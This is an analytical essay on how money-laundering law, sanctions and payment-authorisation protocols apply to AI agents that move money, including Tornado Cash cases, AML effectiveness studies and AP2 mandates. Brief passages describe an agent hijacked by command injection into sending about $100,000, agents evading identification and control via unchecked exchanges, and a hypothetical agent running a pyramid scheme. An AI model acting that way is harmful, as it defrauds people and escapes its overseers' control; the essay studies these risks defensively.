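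The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022. It said criminals had used the service to launder more than $7 billion, including about $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. The larger figure appears to cover everything that passed through the service, including money from people who only wanted privacy. Americans could no longer legally use the service, but it still worked for anyone willing to break the law.

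Six users sued, and Coinbase paid for the case. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in their favour. The sanctions statute lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The court reasoned that property must be something that can be owned, and that an owner can normally exclude other people. Nobody, including the people who wrote them, could exclude anyone from the unchangeable pools. The Treasury argued that the code was a contract or a service, but the court found no other party to the supposed contract and considered the code a tool rather than a service. It accepted that the gap in the statute was a real problem and said Congress would have to fix it.

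The ruling covered only the code that nobody could change. In March 2025 the Treasury nevertheless removed Tornado Cash from the list entirely.

### Prosecutors charged the developers

In August 2023 prosecutors in New York charged two of the developers, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money transmitting business. Semenov remained at large. Storm argued that he could not have transmitted money he never controlled. The judge, Katherine Polk Failla, ruled in 2024 that section 1960 does not require control of the money. She also considered more than the pools themselves, because the developers had built and paid for the website most people used to reach them, and held tokens whose value could rise with the service's success.

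Before the trial, the Justice Department dropped the allegation that Storm had failed to register. In August 2025 the jury convicted him of conspiring to transmit money that he knew came from crime, but could not agree on the laundering and sanctions charges. That September, Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. In March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on the two unresolved charges.

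The developers of Samourai Wallet, a bitcoin mixing service, did not hold customers' keys either. FinCEN staff had told prosecutors that the company probably was not a money transmitter under the agency's guidance. But the developers had earned millions of dollars in fees and promoted the service to criminals. They pleaded guilty in 2025 to conspiring to violate section 1960, and the judge sentenced one to five years in prison and the other to four.

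These cases leave American law with one test for who must register and another for who can be prosecuted. Under FinCEN's guidance, the duty to register depends mainly on who controls the money. Prosecutors can also charge people who have no duty to register if they knowingly help to move criminal money. In a speech in August 2025, a senior Justice Department official said the department would not bring new charges of this kind over truly decentralised software if no third party had custody or control and the developer had no criminal intent. A later administration can reverse that policy.

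### The same tests applied to four agents

The table covers the accounts agent from earlier sections, which pays a manufacturer's suppliers, and its hijacked, criminal and ownerless counterparts. All are assumed to pay in stablecoins.

| Agent | Who controls the funds | Who could be licensed | Who could be charged | What could be seized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated | the manufacturer, or a hosted wallet company | the wallet company | the manufacturer, if it knowingly pays for crime | the manufacturer's balance |
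| Hijacked | in effect, the outsider | the wallet company | the outsider | the stolen money, wherever it has gone |
| Criminal | the launderer | any wallet company, and the launderer if paid to move other people's money | the launderer, and a platform that knowingly helps | wallet balances, equipment and property bought with the money |
| Ownerless | whoever can use the key, possibly only the software | possibly only an exchange it uses | whoever launched it, if identifiable and guilty of something | tokens, if someone can freeze them or obtain the key |

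A manufacturer that pays its own bills does not need a licence, and using an AI agent to pay them should not change that. A launderer who moves other people's money for a fee does need one, so prosecutors can charge the launderer with operating without registration even if they can't prove where the money came from.

Licensing helps least when an attacker hijacks an agent. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes an agent called AIxbt that sent an attacker about $100,000 in ether after a command injection attack. Registration would not have made the agent harder to deceive, and nobody can reverse a blockchain transfer the way a bank reverses a card payment. The exchange or wallet company that receives the money may still be able to hold it.

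*Van Loon* probably matters less for the ownerless agent than it first appears. The ruling suggests that the government can't sanction the agent as property if its code is unchangeable and beyond anyone's control. That reasoning doesn't cover the coins in the agent's wallet, because people can own coins. American prosecutors can also bring a civil forfeiture case against the money itself without charging anyone, but they still need someone who can hand it over, such as a stablecoin issuer that can freeze its tokens. If a coin has no issuer, a court order is of little use unless investigators obtain the key.

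### Can investigators always find a responsible person?

Under existing law, an AI agent that is not a legal person can't own assets, make contracts or be liable, according to the Clifford Chance notes. If two wallets trade and neither belongs to a person or company, the blockchain records a settlement that the law does not recognise. In a dispute, it may then be impossible to reconcile the blockchain record with the legal position.

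Some participants at that roundtable thought this needed no new legal theory. They considered the agent's identity a distraction, since courts already deal with the consequences of other software, and one expected the answer to depend on who owns the hardware. If a shop runs an agent on its website, the shop is responsible for it.

An agent that appears ownerless often has a legal owner. If a British company dissolves while its agent is still running, the company's remaining property generally passes to the Crown. Most agents also need computing power and access to a language model, and somebody is paying for both. Investigators can also pursue an operator for years. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran a bitcoin mixer from 2011, and found the forensic evidence linking him to the service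 reliable enough.

Marino and Juels argue that some agents will be beyond this kind of investigation. Developers can already run an agent across a network of computers with sealed hardware, so no single host can inspect or change it. If the agent also uses a pseudonymous wallet, they write, there may be no way even in principle to identify or disable it. They accept that exchanges and hosted wallets remain points of control, but an agent could be told to use, or learn to use, exchanges that don't check their customers.

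"In principle" is probably too strong for most agents today. An agent that depends on a commercial model stops working if the provider closes the agent's account. An agent using a freely downloadable model on a decentralised network would be much harder to stop, though it would still have to pay for computing.

The harder problem may be an agent whose owner is known but not guilty. Marino and Juels imagine an operator who tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings by any method, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme. Fraud requires intent, and the operator may have had none. The victims could perhaps sue for negligence, but an operator who spent $50 on the experiment may have nothing to pay them with. They can't sue the agent, even if its wallet contains all their money. They would need a court to treat that money as the operator's property or as held for them.

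A person nearly always launched the agent, but that person may be unidentifiable, blameless or unable to pay. Lawmakers could partly address this by making anyone who launches an agent with its own wallet liable for the losses it causes, or by requiring a deposit or insurance. These rules would work on people who identify themselves, but might encourage others to hide their identities.

### Prediction: activity will gather just outside the perimeter

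American businesses that process payments by AI agents will increasingly choose designs that avoid holding customers' money. The first enforcement cases against them will target those that held funds or earned fees from criminal payments. Earlier failures happened because the rules applied to particular functions, and a firm could do most of a financial business's work while leaving those functions to others. Liberty Reserve let exchangers handle the cash, Synapse let banks hold the deposits, and the Tornado Cash developers gave up control of the pools. Agent platforms can do the same by changing little more than who holds a key. The facilitators that relay x402 payments are a likely example, since the payer signs each transfer before they submit it, and they apparently can't redirect it.

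Commercial agent platforms differ from Tornado Cash, whose developers could finish the pools and then give up control of them. A commercial platform has to update its models, fix security flaws and collect subscriptions, so it will usually keep some control and have an identifiable owner. Shops and card networks may also insist on regulated partners.

The boundary is different in Britain, where initiating a payment from a customer's account can itself be a regulated activity. The Clifford Chance notes conclude that an agent's operator there must be regulated or work through a regulated firm, even if the operator never holds the money. That rule was designed for payment accounts, such as bank accounts, so it may not cover an agent with its own stablecoin wallet.

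Recent American policy makes the prediction somewhat more likely to come true. On 5 October 2026 FinCEN withdrew two proposed rules (FinCEN 2026). One would have required financial firms to record and report certain transactions with unhosted wallets, and the other would have imposed special measures on cryptocurrency mixing. The Clarity Act, a broad cryptocurrency bill, would exempt some decentralised finance from certain rules, according to a summary in Amendment's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*. The Senate voted 49–50 against taking up the bill, which was still pending in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before January 2027.

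No authority seems to have brought a case against an agent payment business for unlicensed transmission, so all the evidence about enforcement comes from ordinary cryptocurrency services. Binance and Liberty Reserve held funds, Samourai's developers earned fees, and Storm had a financial stake in a service whose users' funds he did not hold. Authorities may simply prefer defendants who have money and have left records of what they knew, and that preference would also apply to agent platforms.

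The forecast about business design would be wrong if, by the end of 2029, banks and registered money transmitters held the funds for most identifiable stablecoin payments, by value, made by American companies' AI agents. The forecast about enforcement would be wrong if, in most of the first ten American cases against agent payment businesses or their developers, the defendants had neither held customers' funds nor profited from the payments.

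## What the reporting system has achieved and what it has cost

Lawmakers could extend anti-money-laundering rules to agent platforms by widening the definition of a money transmitter. Whether that would do much good depends on how well the rules work for the firms they already cover, and most researchers who have studied this are unimpressed.

### A poor verdict, twice

In *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, Nazzari and Reuter (2025) reviewed the evidence from about 35 years of international AML rules and found nothing to suggest that laundering had become rarer, harder or more expensive. Price is a useful measure because launderers who faced serious obstacles would presumably charge their clients more. But data on laundering are so poor that a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed, and Nazzari and Reuter call their verdict tentative.

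Part of the explanation is that a lot of criminal money never needs laundering, and banks can't report money that never reaches them. Sharman (2025), in *The Sixth Bahamas Conference on Financial Crime*, summarises the argument that drug dealers take cash, buy more drugs with it and spend much of the rest on ordinary living.

Nazzari and Reuter also blame governments, banks and supervisors. The countries that pushed hardest for the rules left out important parts at home. The United States, for instance, never properly covered lawyers and estate agents, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?*. Authorities have fined virtually every large American and western European bank, often for violations that involved the board, but the fines seem to have left share prices unchanged or even raised them slightly. Governments rely on banks to police customers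 who make the banks money, and this conflict of interest lies behind the cases at Wachovia, HSBC and TD.

The review does credit the system with helping investigators. In the United States, banks' reports often supply extra details or corroboration in cases against drug traffickers and people smugglers. Levi and Reuter had reached much the same view in 2006, before governments added many more rules over the next two decades. They thought the rules had probably not suppressed much crime but had helped to convict some offenders, though fewer than advocates of following the money had expected.

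### How much criminal money do the authorities catch?

The best-known figure in this debate comes from Ronald Pol, a critic of AML policy, who estimates in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes his calculation that authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

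Pol warns that the data are poorly validated and that his findings "cannot be definitive". Other estimates of the share are higher, with the United Nations putting it at 0.2% in 2011 and Europol at 1.1% for Europe in 2016, according to interest.co.nz. The $3 trillion is the weakest part of the calculation, since nobody can observe it directly and it includes money that criminals spend. If only a third of it passed through financial firms and the authorities actually recovered $6 billion, the interception rate would be 0.6%, six times Pol's figure. The 0.1% is therefore uncertain, but only very large errors would overturn the conclusion that criminals keep nearly all their money.

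His comparison of costs with recoveries is less convincing. The cost estimates come largely from consultancies and vary by a factor of two. More importantly, the comparison counts only recovered money as a benefit. If detectives use bank records to convict a trafficker who has already spent everything, the case adds nothing to Pol's total.

### More reports, but perhaps no more convictions

Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, looked at convictions instead of recovered money. They combined Europol's counts of reports in 28 EU countries from 2006 to 2014 with conviction figures up to 2016. Reports per head rose by almost 240% on average over the period. Because cases take time, they compared each year's reports with convictions up to five years later, using this relationship:

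convictions = A × reports^β

Here A measures how good a country is at turning reports into convictions. Doubling the reports doubles the convictions if β is 1 and has no effect on them if β is 0. When Jensen and colleagues treated every observation as independent, their estimates of β ranged from 0.27 to 0.49. With β at 0.48, a country with twice as many reports would have about 40% more convictions. The result held after they allowed for population, police numbers and the size of the shadow economy.

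They then compared each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between national laws. Once they also allowed for the general rise in both reports and convictions across Europe, the relationship between the two disappeared. They concluded that a country can't count on more reports to produce more convictions.

This does not show that reports are useless. The researchers had only 179 of a possible 308 conviction figures, and none for France, Greece, Latvia, Luxembourg or Malta. Leaving out any one of nine countries made at least one of their simpler estimates statistically insignificant. A modest effect could easily go undetected in data like these. The researchers also counted only laundering convictions, so their figures would not reflect a report that helped convict someone of drug trafficking.

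RUSI's *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken* cites a study of Italian reports from 2009 to 2021, in which one report in 16 contributed to an existing criminal case and one in 99 led to a new one. If a report takes two hours to write, 99 of them take one person about five weeks, which could be worthwhile for a new criminal case. But this calculation leaves out transaction monitoring, which probably costs far more than writing the reports. The researchers also found that accuracy seemed to fall as the number of reports rose.

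### Crying wolf

The economist Előd Takáts had already explained why this might happen. In the model that Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, set out, a bank and the authorities deal with a payment that may or may not be criminal:

1. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, the payment looks either suspicious or clean, though appearances are sometimes wrong.
2. The bank decides whether to report the payment.
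3. The authorities see only whether there is a report, and choose how hard to investigate.
4. If they uncover laundering that the bank did not report, they fine the bank. They never penalise it for reporting an honest customer.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 payments are criminal and monitoring classifies 80% of each kind correctly, so the bank marks 260 payments as suspicious (80 criminal and 180 honest) and 740 as clean (20 criminal and 720 honest). Monitoring costs $20 per payment and a report costs $50, which is realistic if a report takes an hour or two. The authorities can fully investigate 200 payments. If the bank reports only the suspicious payments, the authorities do best in the model by investigating 160 of those and 40 of the unreported ones.

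A payment that looks clean still has a 2.7% chance of being criminal (20 in 740) and a 5.4% chance of being investigated (40 in 740), so the chance of a fine is about 0.15%. If the fine is $20,000, not reporting the payment costs the bank $29 on average, less than the $50 a report costs, so the bank doesn't report it. If the fine is $100,000, not reporting costs $146 on average, so the bank reports the payment even though it looks clean.

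| Fine for a missed report | What the bank does | Reports | Criminal payments caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | skips monitoring and accepts the occasional fine | 0 | 20 |
| $20,000 | reports what looks suspicious | 260 | about 50 |
| $100,000 | reports everything | 1,000 | 20 |

In the last row, the authorities have 1,000 reports but can't tell which ones matter, so they do no better than they would with none. The bank has also spent $50,000 writing them. With these numbers, this problem starts at a fine of about $34,000.

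The result depends on the assumption that a report can't convey how suspicious the bank was. Real reports include a written account, so investigators can rank them and would still get some information from them. But ranking takes time, and a bank that reports mainly to protect itself has little reason to admit that a payment looked fine.

Takáts proposed lower fines, a period free of fines for banks with a good reporting record, and a fee for each report, since every extra report makes the others less useful. He also argued that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the authorities will then investigate more, which already makes a missed report riskier for the bank.

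His American evidence fits the model but doesn't prove it, because a lot else changed in American law enforcement after September 2001. FinCEN's fines for missed reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and reports from banks grew more than twice as fast after 2001 as before. Laundering prosecutions had peaked in 1999.

The Italian evidence is mixed. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that banks filed more reports after an inspection, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) tested directly for crying wolf and, as quoted by Jensen and colleagues, found that Italian bankers were likely to do it. Both findings could be right, because in Takáts's model more pressure improves reporting up to a point and then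 ruins it. Inspections in which someone reads the reports also create a different incentive from fines for failing to file them.

### Lost trade and closed accounts

The most careful measurement of side effects relies on FATF's timetable. FATF evaluates each country about once a decade, in an order it sets well in advance, and countries make most of their improvements in the three years after the evaluation. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, compared countries that had just gone through this with countries that had not. Over the following four years:

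- cross-border trade fell by 3.7%, though by less where a country's rules had become more like its trading partners'
- foreign direct investment rose by 8.1%
- detected laundering cases rose by 31%
- drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption and fraud showed no measurable change

Tighter rules produced more laundering cases without a visible effect on the crimes behind them. Fracassi and colleagues caution that crime data are noisy and four years may be too short. Better detection could also raise recorded crime while deterrence lowers actual crime. The study measures the effect of tightening existing rules, so it can't show what would happen without any rules.

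Some of the harm comes from de-risking, which means closing or refusing whole classes of accounts instead of managing each account's risk. According to Sharman, regulators told banks to judge each customer's risk individually but also threatened fines if they kept a customer who turned out to be too risky. To avoid fines, many banks dropped entire groups, such as the small firms that send migrants' money home. Foreign banks lost correspondent accounts for similar reasons. It is hard to say how many closures AML rules caused, since banks also close accounts that don't make enough money and seldom give reasons.

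The effect on bank customers can be severe. In Maryland Today's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*, Reuter gives the example of a Somali refugee whose bank won't send money to his family because it can't rule out a link to terrorism. The article also describes Alida, a retiree whose bank closed her account after somebody paid a suspicious $10,000 cheque into it. No other bank in Maryland would take her, so she could not receive her Social Security payments and had to borrow from her daughters. Her lawyer concluded that she was a victim of identity theft, and clearing her name took 16 months.

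Account closures have become a political issue in the United States. In 2025 President Trump ordered bank regulators to look for "politicized or unlawful debanking", meaning restrictions based on a customer's politics, religion or lawful business. In June 2026 federal prosecutors in Washington reportedly sent subpoenas to several of the largest banks, asking which customers they had dropped and why, according to Gibson Dunn. These disputes are hard to settle because banks must keep suspicious activity reports secret. A customer dropped over possible laundering may therefore reasonably suspect that the reason was political.

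### The case for the defence

When Nazzari and Reuter presented their review in the Bahamas in January 2025, FATF's vice-president replied that the system was still a work in progress and that the next round of evaluations would focus on results. A stronger objection at the same meeting was that nobody knows what the world would look like without AML rules. Some people may have stayed out of fraud or trafficking because they could not see how to use the money. Criminals may have paid for more complicated schemes than they would have needed without the rules. Neither effect would show up in seizures or convictions.

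This is a fair point, but it can't justify every rule. The system as a whole may deter crime even if its latest expansion adds no further deterrence, and the FATF evaluations are decent evidence that recent tightening has had little quick effect. The authorities could also have measured more. GAO complained in 1981 that nobody knew whether cash reports were worth their cost. More recently, it found that the American agencies fighting illicit finance still don't collect the information needed to judge their joint progress, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?*.

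The system's defenders have a stronger case when it comes to financial records. Judge and Kashyap call the American system expensive but consider its role in law enforcement pivotal, and even Nazzari and Reuter agree that it helps investigators. The evidence of failure mostly concerns banks' attempts to identify unknown criminals, not detectives' use of records to trace a known suspect's money.

### FinCEN's proposal to enforce less

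FinCEN (2026) published a proposal on 10 April to rewrite the AML programme rules for banks, money services businesses, casinos and eight other kinds of firm. The proposal would limit action over badly run programmes to significant or systemic failures. It would also require bank supervisors to give FinCEN at least 30 days' notice, and a chance to comment, before formally finding fault with a bank's programme.

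The proposal resembles the fine-free period that Takáts suggested. It should reduce the pressure on a bank that has a sound programme but worries about missing one launderer, though not on a bank like TD, whose failure to screen 92% of transactions would surely count as systemic. The risk is that supervisors would become too slow or cautious to catch the next TD, leaving banks in the first row of the table, where monitoring isn't worth paying for.

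The complaints that banks spend too little on monitoring and that they report too much can both be true. HSBC had four people reviewing its wire alerts, and a bank can be that negligent and still report anything its staff notice. This suggests that regulators should punish banks heavily for failing to monitor or monitoring badly, and lightly for individual missed reports. FinCEN's proposal moves in that direction, provided that supervisors still check what a programme does, not just its design.

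The comment period closed on 9 June 2026. The rule was still a proposal in late August, according to the accounting firm BDO. If FinCEN adopts it as drafted, it will take effect 12 months after the agency issues the final version (K2 Integrity, 2026), so it can't change enforcement before the second half of 2027.

### A $5 report and a refused platform

If lawmakers put agent platforms under the same reporting duty and fines, the main change in Takáts's model would be the cost of a report. A language model can draft one in seconds, so with a quick human check it might cost $5 instead of $50. The $20,000 fine that previously worked well would then make the platform report everything, because not reporting a clean payment would still cost $29 on average, more than the report itself. Takáts warned in 2006 that technology would probably make reports cheaper and could lead to crying wolf.

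Lowering the fine would not be enough in this example, because the platform needs a fine of at least $4,900 to make $20 of monitoring worthwhile, but any fine above $3,400 makes it report every payment. A $45 fee per report would restore the old balance. Cheaper monitoring would too, if the fine also came down. With monitoring at $2 per payment, every cost would be a tenth of what it was, and a $2,000 fine would have the same effect as a $20,000 fine did before.

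More accurate monitoring would also help. If AI raised accuracy from 80% to 90%, fines between about $9,500 and $16,800 would work even if each report cost only $5. The outcome depends on whether AI gets better at recognising criminal payments as fast as it makes reports cheaper to write. Recognition may improve slowly for agent payments because there are few confirmed examples of criminal agents to learn from. Investigators can also use AI to sort the reports, and software could attach a probability to each one, which would weaken the model's assumption that all reports look alike. But a platform that fears fines has a reason to inflate the probabilities.

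Monthly cash reports roughly quadrupled in the year after the Bank of Boston case, even though each one still took a person's time. Those reports followed a fixed rule. A similar surge in machine-written reports of suspicious activity would be harder to use, because the wording could be fluent and detailed whether or not anything was wrong.

The bank in Takáts's model has to accept the payment, but a real bank can turn the customer away. Suppose a bank earns $30,000 a year from an agent platform and sees a 1% annual chance of a laundering case that would cost it $10 million. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so the bank refuses the platform, even if nearly all the platform's customers are honest. It might refuse every agent platform without examining any of them, which is how the remittance firms lost their accounts. Lighter enforcement would make refusal less attractive. The debanking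 order might also discourage refusal, since agent platforms are lawful businesses, but nobody seems to have tested whether the order protects them.

Outsiders would struggle to detect either problem early. Published totals of suspicious activity reports don't show how many were worth reading, and a platform that is refused service may never learn why. The clearest public signs would be a jump in reports from payment firms without a matching rise in investigations, and bank terms of service that exclude agents altogether.

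Record-keeping carries much less of this risk. A duty to keep a payment's mandate and the principal's identity doesn't require anyone to guess who is a criminal, so larger fines can't lead to a flood of speculative reports. The records also support the part of the system that even its critics think works. Banks would still have some reason to refuse platforms that couldn't produce the records, but a platform could fix that by starting to keep them, whereas remittance firms were refused because of the business they were in.

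## Identifying AI agents and proving who authorised them, 2025–2026

A duty to keep records of each payment's mandate and the principal's identity would be cheap to meet only if agents produced both in a form that other firms could check. AP2, Google's protocol for mandates, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets shops recognise approved agents, show how this could work.

Both rely on digital signatures. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed a document and that nobody has changed it since. A signature doesn't show whether the document is true or who holds the key.

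### Buying the shoes with a mandate

Suppose the customer who wants running shoes for under $120 will be in meetings all morning, so the agent has to buy them alone. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, combined with Visa's scheme, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates, which set limits but don't yet refer to a particular purchase. The checkout mandate covers one pair of running shoes in the customer's size from any of three named shops. The payment mandate allows up to $120 from one card. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
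2. The customer reads and approves them on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model involved. The agent receives the signed mandates. The sample mandate in AP2's *Agent Authorization* expires after an hour.
3. The agent finds a $104 pair and sends the shop a signed request. The shop checks the signature with the agent's public key, as Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes.
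4. The shop replies with a signed checkout listing the shoes and the price. The agent creates closed mandates, which apply only to that checkout, and signs them with its own key.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the customer's bank. The bank confirms that $104 is within the limit and releases a payment credential, such as a card token.
6. The agent gives the shop the checkout mandates and the credential. The shop confirms that the customer authorised these shoes from this shop. Its payment processor confirms that the credential belongs to this checkout and takes the payment. The agent then gets signed receipts.

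A customer who is present can skip the open mandates and approve the final checkout directly.

In the third step, the shop or its web infrastructure provider checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* notes that websites used to classify automated visitors by their internet address and the software name they gave, both of which are easy to fake. The agent can also tell the shop that it intends to buy and whether the customer already has an account there. Visa's *From bot to buyer* describes other companies' agent protocols as complementary to its own, so a shop could plausibly use Visa's alongside another.

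| Party | What it can verify | What it need not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Visa approved the agent, and the customer authorised these shoes from this shop | the customer's spending limit |
| Customer's bank | the customer approved the card and the limit, and the agent holds the right key | which shoes the agent bought |
| Shop's payment processor | the payment credential belongs to this checkout | why the agent chose this shop |

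Keeping the limit from the shop is useful because a shop that knew about the $120 might raise its price. For the buyer whose agent had a £200 limit and found a £202 product, the design requires the bank to reject the payment and the agent to ask the customer for a new mandate.

AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary software has to do all the checking, even at a shop that uses a language model to talk to customers. One rule seems inconsistent with this because it relies on the agent to obey it. The agent must not reuse an open mandate unless the first shop has rejected it, which is meant to stop it from buying twice. The two shops can't see each other's sales, but the bank would see both payments and could refuse the second, though the general verification rules don't tell it to check for reuse.

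The mandate is also only as reliable as the party that vouches for the customer's approval. In one of AP2's two models, an outside issuer, which could be the customer's bank, provides a credential that the customer can use with many agents. In the other, the agent platform obtains the approval on its own screen and signs the mandate itself. The second model is simpler, but every shop and bank must decide which platforms to trust. It is also clearly weaker against laundering, because the platform wants fees from the customers it vouches for.

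### A sub-agent and a revoked key

Suppose the shopping agent hires another agent that specialises in discontinued shoes. If the specialist only searches, nothing changes, because the shopping agent still signs the purchase. If the specialist has to buy the shoes, it can't use the mandate, because the mandate contains the shopping agent's public key and the specialist doesn't have the matching private key. The shopping agent could share its private key, but then nobody could tell which agent had signed. The customer could sign a second mandate for the specialist, but only if they are available to do so.

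AP2 leaves handovers between agents "outside the scope" of the current version. One proposal to fill the gap, *Agent Passport System* (2026), a draft standard from July, sets out chains of delegation in which each handover can keep or narrow the authority but never widen it. The shopping agent could pass on permission to spend $110 within half an hour, and the specialist could not turn that into $115. This would preserve the link to the customer that nested bank accounts used to hide. Even with this rule, somebody has to add up the spending, because the shopping agent could let two specialists spend $110 each and exceed the customer's $120 limit.

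Suppose the customer signed at 10:00, and at 10:20 the platform discovers that an outsider has hijacked the shopping agent. Visa removes the agent from its registry. At 10:25 the agent contacts a shop. Its signature is still valid because the outsider controls the real agent and its key. The shop will refuse the agent if it checks the current registry, but not if it relies on a copy it saved at 10:00.

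The mandate doesn't expire until 11:00. AP2's authorisation model describes no procedure for withdrawing a mandate early, and the main specification recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. A short expiry is reasonable for a single purchase, such as a pair of shoes, but this approach gives little protection for a mandate to spend £100 a month. The bank can still refuse the payment if someone tells it about the hijacking.

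*Agent Identity Protocol*, another draft standard, by Singla, would give each agent an identity that services can look up. Without one, Singla writes, "Compromised agents cannot be reliably stopped." An earlier version, *AIP* (2026), would require services to check the registry at every interaction, use only short-lived credentials and, before any sensitive operation, confirm in real time that nobody had revoked the credential. This would have caught the hijacked agent at 10:25, but it would also make every payment depend on the registry working, and the registry's operator could learn a lot about who deals with whom. If the shopping agent had hired others, the shop would need to check the whole chain, since a specialist's own credential might still look valid.

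### The know-your-agent pilots

"Know your agent" is the industry's name for checks on what an agent is, who is behind it and what it may do. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes two pilots that tried such checks on business payments.

In the first, a live pilot using real invoices, Visa worked with BILL and Billtrust, which run payment software for buyers and suppliers. After the buyer approves an invoice, an AI agent starts the payment. Billtrust uses Visa's protocol to authenticate the agent, and BILL then completes the payment.

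The second involved Kinexys, the blockchain unit of J.P. Morgan's payments business, and the South Korean card company Hyundai Card. Hyundai Card's agent managed a euro account in Frankfurt and could request currency trades to keep enough money in it. Kinexys's own AI agent verified the other agent's identity and authority and compared each request with a mandate that Hyundai Card had signed. Kinexys's agent could execute the trade, send it to a person for review or refuse it. The companies have completed the first phase, which tested one agent dealing with one other. Later phases are supposed to connect one agent with many.

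The companies in the two pilots do not seem to have published how many payments the agents made, how many legitimate requests the checks blocked or whether anyone tried to fool the checks. These companies were established businesses that had agreed to work together, and J.P. Morgan presumably knew who Hyundai Card was before its agent made a request. The pilots therefore tested whether an agent could prove that a known company had authorised it, and they provide little evidence that the same checks would work on agents acting for strangers.

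Recognition of agents across different payment systems is at an earlier stage. In September 2026 the payments company Ant International began working with Visa and Mastercard on a way for card networks, wallets and marketplaces to recognise each other's trusted agents, using a platform convened by Singapore's central bank (Gordon, 2026, *'Know your agent'*). The FIDO Alliance, the standards body that took over AP2, also received Verifiable Intent from Mastercard, which had developed it with Google. According to the alliance's technology chief, Nishant Kaushik, AP2 sets out how a customer defines and communicates an agent's authority, and Verifiable Intent turns this into evidence that others can check. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* was still labelled a draft, version 0.1.

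### Does an agent need an identity?

Some lawyers and payment specialists still consider an agent's identity a distraction, because the bank already knows its customer. In *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Munday similarly starts from the premise that an agent is always deployed by a person, who keeps the legal responsibility. Some participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable thought Britain only needed to apply its existing payment-initiation rules to a new way of giving permission.

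The opposing argument is mainly about scale. Software can create millions of wallets in seconds, and an agent may exist for only one task, so it may be gone before a bank finishes checking it as it would a customer. Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, told the conference that Gordon covered, "You need to know your agents much more than you know your customers". Ant Digital sells technology to businesses and may profit from new checks, but the problem is real. If a company runs 400 agents and an outsider hijacks one, a bank that can identify only the company must block all 400 or none.

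To solve that problem, each agent needs its own key and a way to cancel it, but not legal status, a reputation or a permanent entry in a registry. One proposal at the roundtable would use existing technology to let the user sign a credential for the agent, which the agent presents when it pays. The credential can expire with the agent, and everything the agent does can be traced to the user. This gives the first group its responsible customer and the second group a way to tell agents apart.

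The two sides still disagree about agents that nobody vouches for. A lasting identity would help a shop that wants to know whether an unfamiliar agent has paid its bills before, even if the agent's owner stays anonymous. It would help investigators much less, because they could know an agent's payment history and still not know who owns it.

Who should run the checks is also unsettled. Munday notes that the card networks' methods of identifying agents are inconsistent with each other and with those on blockchains, and asks whether a central body should make agent identity compulsory, much as banks must identify customers. Participants in the roundtable expected shops to decide in practice by choosing which agents to accept. That could happen faster than legislation, but shops mostly care about being paid and have little reason to ask where the money came from.

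### Proof of authority does not trace the money

The Clifford Chance notes separate two problems. A shop or bank wants to know whether an agent has permission to make a payment, while an investigator wants to know whose money it is, how they got it and who ended up with it.

AP2 is designed to prove that the customer authorised the payment. The payment mandate names the payee and the amount, but in the sample in AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the customer's credential reveals only the last four digits of the card, the card network and an identifier. Hiding the customer's name protects their privacy, and the bank that issued the card still knows who they are. But the shop can't learn from a valid mandate where the money came from, and the bank can't learn who owns the shop.

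Investigators can also trace stablecoin transfers without proof of authority, because a public ledger shows transfers whether or not anyone authorised them. The ledger doesn't name the principal, but a mandate could if it came with the payment and someone had properly checked the principal's identity.

Mandates could help investigators more than they do now. The shop's record of what the agent bought and the bank's record of the payment contain the same transaction number. Comparing them might expose a sham sale, such as a $9,000 payment for a $90 product. However, AP2 leaves others to decide how long firms keep mandates and how anyone retrieves them. Its designers write that an automatic way to fetch the shop's record would be very useful, but they have not specified one. They were thinking of customer disputes, which usually arise within months, whereas laundering investigations can take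 years.

### When the agent buys the wrong thing in America

A mandate can show that an agent broke its instructions. Under American consumer law, the customer may have to pay anyway.

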